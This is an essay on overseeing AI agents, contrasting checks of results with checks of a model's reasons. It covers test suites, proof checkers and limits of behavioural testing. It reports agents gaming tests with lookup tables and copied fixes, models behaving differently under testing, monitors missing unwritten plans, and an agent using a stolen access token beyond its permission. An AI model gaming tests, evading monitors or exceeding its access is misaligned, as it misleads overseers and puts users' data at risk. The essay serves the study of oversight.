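# Checking what an AI model does and checking why it does it

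## What it means to check a result and to check a reason

Overseeing an AI model means examining what it does so that people can correct it, restrict it or decide how far to rely on it. An overseer can ask whether a piece of the model's work is good, and also why the model produced it. Engineers have many ways to judge quality, including software tests, measurements and computer-checked proofs. They have fewer ways to find out a model's reasons, and according to one argument in AI safety, these methods are falling behind as models improve.

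A software example shows how checking a result differs from checking a reason. A hotel's booking program miscounts the nights of any stay that runs past 29 February, and an engineer passes the fault report to an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an agent, roughly, as a system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue a goal, with little or no human supervision. The agent reads the code, works for an hour and submits a patch, a set of changes to the program. Four of the program's twenty tests failed before the patch, and now all twenty pass.

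The test report is the same whether the agent found and corrected the faulty leap-year rule or looked up which dates the tests use and wrote code that returns the expected number for those dates, without fixing the rule.

Agents sometimes take the shortcut. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests that tried one feature at a time and hidden tests that combined those features as ordinary users would. Every model could reach a near-perfect score on the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones, and in the worst case among the longest tasks the gap reached 100 points. One agent, asked to build a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run), produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

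Zhao and colleagues treat any such gap as a sign that the agent gamed the tests. That is probably too strong, because an agent that tried to build a working database but connected its parts incorrectly would also show a gap. The lookup table is harder to explain as an honest attempt.

Hidden tests would not expose every shortcut. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines agents that try to recover the real fix from their environment. People who build training tasks usually copy a project's whole repository and reset it to a point before the fix, but the copy can still contain the corrected code. An agent that finds this code can submit a correct patch without having worked out anything about leap years. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists similar conduct, including an agent that requested the fix from the website hosting the project. It also lists "evaluator-aware patching", in which an agent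 reasons about hidden tests or the grading software when choosing its final patch.

### Outcome checks and reason checks

An outcome check tests whether a result meets a stated standard, regardless of what produced it. A reason check identifies which considerations an output depended on and tests whether they were the right ones.

Let *x* be the task, including the fault report, the code and the tests, and let *y* be the patch. An outcome check computes a verdict V(*x*, *y*), pass or fail. The model is not an input to V, so two agents that submit the same patch for the same task must get the same verdict. A reason check must also take the model into account. Let M(*x*) be what model M produces from *x*. To learn whether the patch depended on some consideration, an overseer needs to know what M(*x′*) would be, where *x′* differs from *x* only in that consideration.

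The engineer could change the expected answer in one of the booking program's tests to a wrong number and run the agent again. If the new patch returns the wrong number for that date, the agent was following the test. If the patch still follows the calendar, the agent was not relying on that number. Researchers call this a counterfactual test. Models' outputs are partly random, so the engineer would have to rerun the agent many times and compare how often each kind of patch turns up.

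In a reason check, the engineer must find out whether the agent relied on the tests and also judge whether it should have. Sometimes it should, because a test may be the only place where the hotel has recorded a rule the agent needs, such as that a guest who arrives after midnight pays for the night before.

Outcome checks also have a weakness unrelated to reasons. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research, separates the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool runs and the verdict the tool reports. A sound tool guarantees the step from artefact to verdict, but not that the artefact matches the claim. Here the claim is that the leap-year fault has gone, the artefact is the patched program and twenty tests, and the verdict is twenty passes. If the tests cover too few dates, the engineer can write more, but even a perfect set of tests would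 not show whether the agent worked out the fix or copied it.

### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out the usual division of reasons into three kinds. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent acted. An explanatory reason is whatever explains why an agent acted, and it may be a cause that the agent would not recognise.

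Othello's case illustrates all of these. Desdemona's supposed infidelity motivates him to kill her. She has been faithful, so he has no normative reason to do it (leaving aside whether infidelity could ever be one). His belief in Iago's lie explains the killing.

The most important case for oversight is correct behavior that could have more than one motive. Immanuel Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, better known as the *Groundwork*, describes a prudent tradesman who charges everyone the same fixed price, including children. His customers get honest service, but Kant denies that this shows the man is honest on principle, since his own advantage required it. In the philosopher Velleman's version, one shopkeeper gives correct change to attract more customers, while another would rather shortchange people and refrains only because duty forbids it.

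The shopkeeper who wants repeat business has a normative reason to give customers their change, because the money belongs to them. His motivating reason is that honest dealing brings people back. The full explanation might include a scandal over false weights that ruined a rival years ago, though he never thinks about it. An outcome check consists of counting the coins he hands over, and he passes it every time.

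Kant wanted to know whether the shopkeeper's act had moral worth. An overseer is usually more concerned with the practical question of how the shopkeeper will treat a customer who is leaving town tomorrow.

Someone who acts on the right consideration may still not be acting for the right reason. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Julia Markovits, in which someone runs into a burning house because a child inside needs help, but cares only about the praise and reward that will follow. Philosophers disagree about what this rescuer lacks. Some think it is the right desire, and others think it is a grasp of why the child's danger matters. A reason check that tested only whether the action depended on the child being inside would pass this rescuer. A similar check could pass an agent that attends to the fault report only because doing so has tended to score well.

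### How a model comes to produce a patch

A large language model is a neural network, a system of adjustable numerical weights, that predicts text. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing and code, then train it further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. An agent is a large language model connected to tools, so that some of the text it writes is run as commands.

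Many current models write at length while they work, before giving a final answer or taking an action. This text is called the chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence without writing something down. On a long enough problem, the model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and an overseer can read it.

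Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to use this text well. The model attempts a task, a grader assigns a score called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome-based reward depends only on the final result. With process supervision, the alternative, the developer also rewards or penalises the reasoning itself.

The outcome-based version is simple to build for programming tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* describes the usual method, which is to take a real bug from a public project, restore the code to its state before the fix, and reward the agent if its final version passes tests that the original code failed. This reward is an outcome check in the strict sense above, so it does not distinguish between different reasons for passing. If the agent passes by fitting its patch to the tests, training strengthens that habit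 just as it would strengthen a real repair.

### What counts as a model's reason

A model's motivating reason is the consideration its output depended on. If changing the tests would have changed the patch, but changing the fault report would not have, the tests were the model's reason. This definition makes no claim about consciousness. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to motivation, studying it through its effects on choice, effort and performance to avoid the question of inner experience.

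Whether models have reasons in any fuller sense is disputed. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that they do not. On this account, moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to its actions, and commitment requires states that mean something to the agent itself. A language model samples tokens from a learned distribution, and Keshet holds that this randomness varies the output without making the model its author. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a wider group of sceptics, some of whom say that AI systems can act in accordance with reasons but not for them. Kant similarly distinguished acting in conformity with duty from acting from duty.

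*Against Coercion* (2026) disagrees, arguing that current models arguably respond to reasons already, and that a weak form of this capacity is enough, since people do not always choose the best action either. Millière and Buckner think much depends on what reasoning means. Some philosophers require a reasoner to take its premises as justifying its conclusion, and by that standard the case that models reason is tenuous. Others require only general, rule-like transitions between internal representations, and evidence that models make these is growing. Millière and Buckner also warn against inferring that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them. Keshet's argument relies on a similar inference.

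People can oversee models without settling this dispute. Keshet accepts that people can judge a model's outputs against norms, and the sceptical argument does not rule out that a patch depends on a test file. Normative reasons may require even less of a model. Watkins (2024), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues that they apply to things that are not agents, so, for example, there is a reason for a smoke detector to go off when smoke reaches it. If so, it makes sense to say that the coding agent had reason to correct the leap-year rule, whatever sort of thing the agent is.

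### The argument in four premises

The claim that reason checks are falling behind outcome checks rests on four premises.

1. Overseers can check many results without knowing how a model produced them.
2. Results do not fix reasons.
3. The evidence overseers have about a model's reasons is unreliable, and it does not keep pace with the model's capability.
4. Some oversight tasks need reasons.

If all of them hold, overseers of better models will still be able to tell good work from bad in many fields, but they will know less and less about why a model did what it did, including in cases where they need to know.

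The least controversial claim is that many results can be checked without examining the reasons behind them. A customer can count their change without knowing the shopkeeper's motives, and proof-checking software applies the same test to a professor's proof and a model's. But not all results can be checked this way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. It proposes supervising agents while they run. Even then, an overseer who watches each action may still be checking only smaller outcomes rather than the agent's reasons.

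The gap between results and reasons follows almost directly from the definitions. Millière and Buckner note that models can be "right for the wrong reasons", as when a test question resembles something in the training data or a superficial pattern happens to match the correct answers. Varied tests can in principle separate the rival explanations, since a lookup table fails on the first date it doesn't contain. Dependence shows up in what a model does across many inputs, so a complete record of its results would settle what it depended on. But no overseer has that record, and the input that would reveal the dependence may be one that nobody thinks to try or can test safely.

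The premise about evidence contains two claims that need separate support. On unreliability, Korbak and colleagues concede that a chain of thought is an incomplete record and can look harmless while the reasoning that matters happens inside the network. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also distinguish three things: whether a model's reasoning can be read, whether it is faithful (an accurate report of what produced the answer), and whether a monitor detects misconduct from it. In one of their studies, a jury of three language models judged another model's security analyses using the code, the written reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. On 59 analyses, the jury's verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 53%. Two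 people with the same material agreed moderately well, so the poor result was at least partly due to the jury. The sample is small and covers only one kind of monitor.

None of this shows a trend. Supporting the claim about keeping pace requires measuring successive models, and the theory gives reasons both for and against it. Korbak and colleagues argue that harder tasks force models to write out more of their reasoning, which should help an overseer. But they also expect that as models become able to do more complex reasoning internally, fewer tasks will force them to write it out.

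People who accept everything else may still disagree about whether any task requires checking an agent's reasons. If the hotel wants only a working calendar, a fix the agent copied serves as well as one it worked out. But if the engineer is deciding whether to give the same agent the payment code, which has no tests, a copied fix is poor evidence of how the agent will do. A critic can answer that the engineer should write tests for the payment code, or try the agent on it under supervision, instead of checking its reasons. To defend the premise that some tasks require checking reasons, one has to name a task for which no set of results an overseer could realistically collect would be enough.

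## How results are checked and when a good result is enough

The hotel's engineer can run twenty tests in a few seconds on a patch that took the agent an hour to write. Many tasks are much faster to check than to do, and they are the best evidence that overseers can check results without knowing how a model produced them.

### Why checking can cost less than finding

Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 10,403. A slow method is to divide by each prime in turn. The first 25 primes, from 2 to 97, all leave a remainder. The 26th, 101, divides evenly and gives the other factor, 103. Checking the pair takes one multiplication. If *x* is 10,403 and *y* is the proposed pair, the checker V(*x*, *y*) multiplies the two numbers and accepts if the product is *x*.

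A quicker way to find the factors of 10,403 is to notice that it is one less than 102 squared. Since *n*² − 1 = (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1), the factors are 101 and 103. Multiplying them gives 10,403 whether a person used this shortcut, tried divisors one by one or copied the answer from a neighbour.

The difference in effort between finding factors and checking them becomes enormous with larger numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding them from the product is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this. Cook applies the point to generative AI, whose unreliability matters less where its output is easy to check.

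How far an overseer can rely on accepted answers depends on both the checker and the model. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. The overseer needs ten attempts, on average, for each accepted answer, but can rely on all the accepted ones. If the checker also accepts a fraction *f* of wrong answers, and the model is right with probability *p*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is (1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *f* at 1%, that share is about 8% when *p* is 10%, and about half when *p* is 1%. A weak model therefore needs a very strict checker, and *f* can rise if training rewards the model for whatever the checker accepts.

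Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, but others are as hard to check or harder. The AI researcher Jason Wei gave examples of each in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Work done beforehand can make checking easier. Once someone has written an answer key, a competition problem is trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for a program.

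Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It helps if people agree on what a good solution is, and if a checker takes only seconds, can handle many solutions at once, gives verdicts that track quality closely, and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. In reinforcement learning, each verdict can serve as the reward, so a fast and accurate checker can supply many reliable rewards for training. Later that year, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Andrej Karpathy similarly called verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI can learn. He added that the model must be able to start a task afresh and attempt it many times.

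Wei's evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular, so the results are little evidence of how models would have done on tasks that are hard to check. The "law" also covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so the 1,000-digit primes don't contradict it. It is safer to treat the law as a tendency. Even so, it suggests that models will improve fastest where outcome checks work best.

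### Test suites and proof checkers

A test suite runs a program on a fixed list of inputs and compares each output with the one the test writers expected. Suppose a hotel's booking program accepts any arrival date in the next ten years and any stay of up to 30 nights. It must handle about 110,000 combinations, and a suite of twenty tests checks only twenty of them. A computer could run the rest quickly, but someone would have to supply the right answer for each. Most programs have far too many possible inputs for a computer to try them all.

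A proof can cover every input at once. Lean is a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs. A small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. In a talk, *Lean* (2026), Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, described how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean. The new version passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

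People can use Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, to verify a proof without understanding it. According to a Lean talk (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified a proof by Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician who still had doubts about it. The team found that the proof needed only minor corrections, and they simplified the argument without fully understanding it.

Formal checking can also catch mistakes that expert readers missed. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, had AI agents write a Lean proof of a theorem in quantum complexity theory, which studies what quantum computers can compute and verify. The agents produced 126,367 lines in 63 days. The project corrected conditions and error bounds in the published proof and improved the main result. People supervised the work partly to prevent "statement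 drift", in which the formal statement gradually departs from the theorem it is supposed to express.

Proof checkers have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Someone had already published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, that relied on the bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* records that the developers fixed it within an hour of the report. Using a second checker written by someone else reduces this risk, although a proof could in principle exploit a different bug in each.

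### A counterexample anyone can check

The strongest case for outcome checks comes from the mathematics that AI produced in 2026. One of the best examples concerns the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps. Such a map turns a list of *n* complex numbers into another list of *n*, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two different points always land in different places when they are close enough together. According to the conjecture, the same would then be true of any two points, and another polynomial map would undo the first.

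In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions in what Monash Lens calls a very casual social media post. The announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. With *x*, *y* and *z* as the three inputs, its three outputs are:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
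- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A reader can do half the check by hand. At the point (0, 0, −1/4) the outputs are −1/4, 0 and 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2. The top line then gives −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4, and the other two lines give 0. Two different points have the same outputs, so the map has no inverse. The other half is to confirm that the determinant equals −2 everywhere, which takes some algebra. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short piece of computer algebra that does this. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

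The map disproves the conjecture, so nobody needed to ask how Fable found it or whether Fable had good reasons for trying it.

But the check doesn't explain why the example works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that in its bare form the example looks like "a massive miracle". The outputs have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18, with about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant term, yet all of these are zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so three of them have only 360 to adjust, far fewer than the number that must cancel. Tao judged that brute force would be highly unlikely to find the map.

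Tao then rebuilt it from a familiar operation, multiplying polynomials. Multiplying a linear polynomial *L* by a quadratic *Q* gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been *L*, so three different pairs (*L*, *Q*) give the same cubic. This explains why separate points land in the same place. Tao next required *L* and *Q* to have no root in common, and fixed their scale. If *L* and *Q* then change very slightly, *L*'s root stays apart from the other two, so one can still tell from the cubic which root it is. This explains why points close together do not land in the same place.

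However, these pairs form a four-dimensional space of the wrong shape. To get a counterexample, Tao had to cut out a three-dimensional slice that polynomial changes of variable could turn into ordinary three-dimensional space. There are essentially three kinds of slice, and only one works. Tao proved by calculation that it works, but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that account for which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they could not explain the coefficients.

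Mathematicians want explanations like these because they may help with the next problem, such as the conjecture in two dimensions, which was still open when Tao wrote. These explanations cover why the map works, not how Fable came to propose it, so Tao's reconstruction could be right in every detail even if Fable did nothing like it.

### Checking that the theorem is the right one

The Jacobian conjecture has a short, agreed statement, but in October 2026 a committee of five physicists took on a harder case, an AI proof from OpenAI that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof came with a version in Lean. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la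 preuve secrète* that the rest of the material ran to 1,147 pages.

In early November the committee was still checking that the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Its members later explained why this mattered in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). A computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard part is finding out "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test was a bit too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Proof checkers don't check attribution, and the committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

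The Xena project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that contains a mistake. The theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's whole numbers include zero, and the Lean version doesn't exclude it, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, because Lean would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be worse, since Lean would accept a worthless proof of it.

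Longer statements are much harder to inspect. The AI company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to the Xena blog, about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily assume it did.

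### Where outcome checks run out

Ordinary work seldom comes with a precise theorem to prove. Alperen Keles, who writes about software verification, asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system. Each tests what seems important, and the program can have a flaw that neither thought of. Even a proof may cover too little. A natural standard for a compression program is that decompressing a file must return the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged meets that standard without compressing anything. A layperson can see that a large website's pages load but not whether it stores passwords safely, although Wei gives such a site as an example of something any layperson can check quickly.

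Safety properties are hard to verify because they usually have to hold for every input. A single failure disproves the claim that a property holds, but successful tests prove it only if they cover every case.

A long online debate began with a challenge to the idea that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops. Critics replied that the comparison is unfair, since the writer chooses one easy program while the checker has to handle all of them. An overseer can reject any program unless it obviously stops or comes with a proof that it does. The same reply works for factoring. It is easy to make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. Such a number is hard to recognise on its own, but whoever made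 it can provide the primes too.

The sceptics then turned to cases where someone is trying to fool the checker. A programmer can hide a security hole in any one place, so an inspector has to search everywhere. The optimists answered that a second AI could do the hard work of searching, and that a hole is easy to confirm once somebody points to it. A sceptic objected that repairing each reported hole never shows that none are left. Another pointed out that people would mostly miss flaws that are hard to confirm, so the shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

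Much of this depends on whether the overseer can dictate the form of the work. Many websites do not let users post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because harmful HTML is hard to recognise. They accept a simpler format that is much easier to make safe. This example supports the optimists, but the restriction works because users lose little by it. An overseer who rejected every program too complicated to verify would lose much of the software that people now use.

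Some results also come too late to guide a decision. Testing the bison diet would take years, and before the results came in, people would have to decide whether to eat it. Some AI research has the same problem.

### The case that results are enough

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. For example, someone who recognises a friend's face knows who it is without being able to list its features. By this standard, a doctor could justifiably believe a scan-reading program with a good enough record, even if nobody understood how it worked.

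Reliability always holds over some range of cases, though. Someone who reliably recognises a friend in daylight may not do so at night across a field. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote examines reliabilism as one response to opaque medical software, and argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a program will work in new settings, or harder for doctors to use its output well.

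The philosopher Alex John London applied a similar argument to medicine in 2019. He argued that doctors can rarely explain why a treatment works in the way a structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, though critics of opaque software often assume they can. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In London's view, patients' health suffers when a more accurate program is rejected because nobody can explain it.

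A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die is the hardest case for the view that a good result is enough. The network was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated people with asthma as lower risk than the general population. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept them alive. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could do without intensive care might have killed patients with asthma. The researchers who found the problem preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

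London replied that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard treatment, which was the question its data could answer, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question. London therefore proposed treating such programs like drugs, with regulators approving each one for specific uses, trials comparing it with existing care, and hospitals continuing to audit it.

That is a good rule, but someone has to notice that the question has changed. Testing the program's accuracy on the hospital's records could not reveal the danger, because asthmatics in those records did die less often. Someone had to compare the ranking with what doctors know about asthma. Other medical ethicists argue that patients may do better with a less accurate program that their doctors can interpret, because the benefit depends on how doctors use the output. In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman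 finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want it as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. They can often achieve those things directly. For instance, a bank worried about discrimination can compare its program's decisions for similar applicants from different groups.

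This is a stronger objection to interpreting neural networks than to reason checks. The bank could run a counterfactual test without looking inside the program, by submitting the same application twice with only the applicant's sex changed.

### The conditions for relying on results

These arguments work when a model's reasons make no practical difference to the overseer. Suppose two models give equally good results on every case the overseer will use them for. If "good" covers everything the overseer cares about, and the check catches every bad result, the overseer has no practical need to know which model had the better reasons.

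The standard must therefore cover everything that matters. If it omits the size of the compressed file, for example, a model can produce a file that is too large and still pass. The standard must also cover what an agent does while producing its result, because an agent can write a flawless patch but delete a customer database while writing it.

The check must also come before any harm is possible. A trial that shows a drug is dangerous does not help a patient who took it last year. If a bad result is easy to undo, the overseer can check later.

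Finally, the overseer must use the model, or its product, only within the range that the check covered. The safest way to ensure this is to check every answer before using it, as mathematicians do with proofs. Otherwise the overseer has to rely on a sample, which may be weaker evidence than it seems. A program that fails on 14% of bookings still has about a 5% chance of passing twenty tests drawn at random, because 0.86 to the twentieth power is about 0.05. To rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence, the engineer would need about 3,000 random tests without a failure. These figures also assume that future bookings resemble the sampled ones, and a model may behave quite differently outside the tested range.

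The Jacobian counterexample meets all of these conditions. The standard for judging it is exact, mathematicians checked it before building on it, and a single counterexample is all anyone needs. Wei similarly describes the problems that suit AlphaEvolve, Google's system for generating and testing large numbers of candidate solutions. If the task is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones, it doesn't matter whether the method would work for twelve.

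The hotel could get close to this with its calendar. The engineer could compare the patched program's count of nights with a trusted calendar program's for all 110,000 combinations of date and length of stay, and install the patch only if the two agreed every time. The hotel could then rely on that count without knowing whether the agent had understood leap years. The comparison would not cover the next patch the agent writes.

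## Why the same behaviour can come from different reasons

The hotel's engineer cannot tell from a correct calendar whether to trust the agent with other code, so the engineer gives it 100 old faults from the booking program, each with its own tests. The agent repairs all of them.

At least two kinds of agent could have this record. A steady agent looks for the cause of every fault. A conditional agent does so only when a fault comes with tests, and otherwise makes whatever change gets rid of the error message. All 100 faults came with tests, so both agents would submit the same patches. They would submit different patches for the payment code, which has no tests.

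No way of scoring the 100 patches can distinguish these agents. Let π be an agent's policy, the rule that maps what it sees to what it does, and let S be the set of tested tasks. If π₁(*x*) = π₂(*x*) for every *x* in S, the engineer gets the same record of tasks and patches from either agent, so any score calculated from that record is the same. Real agents are partly random, but the argument still holds if, on each tested task, both agents have the same probability of producing any given patch. Any difference between their scores is then due to chance.

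Suppose the engineer thought beforehand that the steady agent was nine times as likely as the conditional one. Both were equally likely to pass the tests, so the odds afterwards are still nine to one. The tests were worth running, though, because they ruled out agents that cannot repair faults at all.

Many policies fit the same record of an agent's behaviour. If only 20 tasks remain untested, and the agent could do each honestly or dishonestly, 2²⁰ policies, or about a million, fit that record.

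### The non-identifiability result

Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable if different values of it would produce the same data. For example, someone who knows only the sum of two numbers cannot work out either number, however often they hear the sum. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this idea to safety tests.

In this framework, an evaluation is a finite set of possible exchanges between a tester and a model. A hypothesis θ describes how the model would behave in every possible exchange, including those outside the evaluation. It gives a probability π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*) that the model takes action *a* after history *h*, given a signal *z*. The signal can be anything the model observes that correlates with being tested, such as a prompt's layout, even if the model doesn't recognise it as a sign of a test.

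The theorem assumes that testers see only a finite part of what the model could do, that the space of hypotheses includes policies that depend on *z*, and that at least two hypotheses agree throughout the evaluation but differ outside it.

The probability of a recorded exchange is a product, with one factor for each thing the tester sends and one for each thing the model does, averaged over the signals that occur during testing. The tester's factors do not depend on the hypothesis, and the model's factors are equal under both hypotheses because the two agree throughout the evaluation. Every possible record is therefore equally probable under both, so no rule for reading the records can distinguish the hypotheses better than chance.

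The theorem has little mathematical content, since its third assumption comes close to stating the conclusion. It is more useful for identifying where a critic has to object. Testing is finite and large models can clearly respond to context, but a critic can doubt that training would ever produce a model that behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere.

Finite testing would leave a gap even without the signal *z*, but because of the signal, more testing of the same kind may not narrow it. Santos-Grueiro simulated two programs that had to cross a ten-by-ten grid containing lava. In every test layout, blue guardrails surrounded the bridge. The first program avoided the lava with or without guardrails. The second took the safe path where guardrails were dense and a risky shortcut where they were not. In 100,000 test runs each, the first failed nine times and the second eight. When only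 half the layouts had guardrails, the first failed 24 times and the second 48,381. Santos-Grueiro designed the programs to behave this way, so the figures illustrate the theorem but are not evidence about real models.

A second, more hopeful result is that a model can act differently in tests and in real use only as far as it can observe a difference between them. Let R be the setting (test or real use, each equally likely) and let Z be everything the model can observe. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. The probability of any action can differ between the two settings by at most √(2 I(Z; R)). Suppose the model's only clue is a yes-or-no signal that is right 55% of the time. Then I(Z; R) is about 0.005 in natural units, and the difference is at most ten percentage points, which is still a lot if the action is deleting a customer database.

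Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers models that depend on the signal by accident as well as deceptive ones. For example, a model trained only on tidy prompts may do worse on untidy ones. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that tests are useless or that a well-behaved model is probably deceiving its testers.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

The engineer would need 3,000 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence. If an agent fails each task with probability *p*, it completes *n* independent tasks without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 3,000, this is about 5%. Any higher failure rate makes a clean run less likely, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound.

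The true rate could be far below this bound, or zero. But a rate of 0.1% would still matter for a widely used agent, which would fail about a thousand times in a million tasks.

The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 tests consist of 30 situations, each reworded 100 times, and the agent treats every rewording alike, the engineer has only 30 separate trials and the upper bound is nearly 10%.

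The bound also applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose 1% of the hotel's real faults come without tests, and the engineer's sample contains none of these. A clean run puts no limit on how often the agent mishandles them. It could fail on every one, so the upper bound on its overall failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the original figure. The conditional agent would pass every test of the usual kind, whether the engineer ran 3,000 or three million.

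OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, provides a real example. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its internal records and had Astra redo the last turn of each, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor then graded any misconduct from 0 to 4, where 4 meant that the act was part of a broader misaligned plan, and gave no 4s. If the tasks are treated as independent, dividing three by 54,218 gives an approximate 95% upper bound of one in 18,000 on the rate of 4s.

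That figure is an upper limit on how often the monitor would give a 4 on tasks like these, not on how often a misaligned plan exists. The monitor relied on Astra's chain of thought, so it could have missed a plan that Astra did not write down. It flagged 34 tasks at level 3. In one, Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. OpenAI warns that its internal tasks differ from those of outside users, and that finding no failures in its tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

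### An agent that learned the wrong goal

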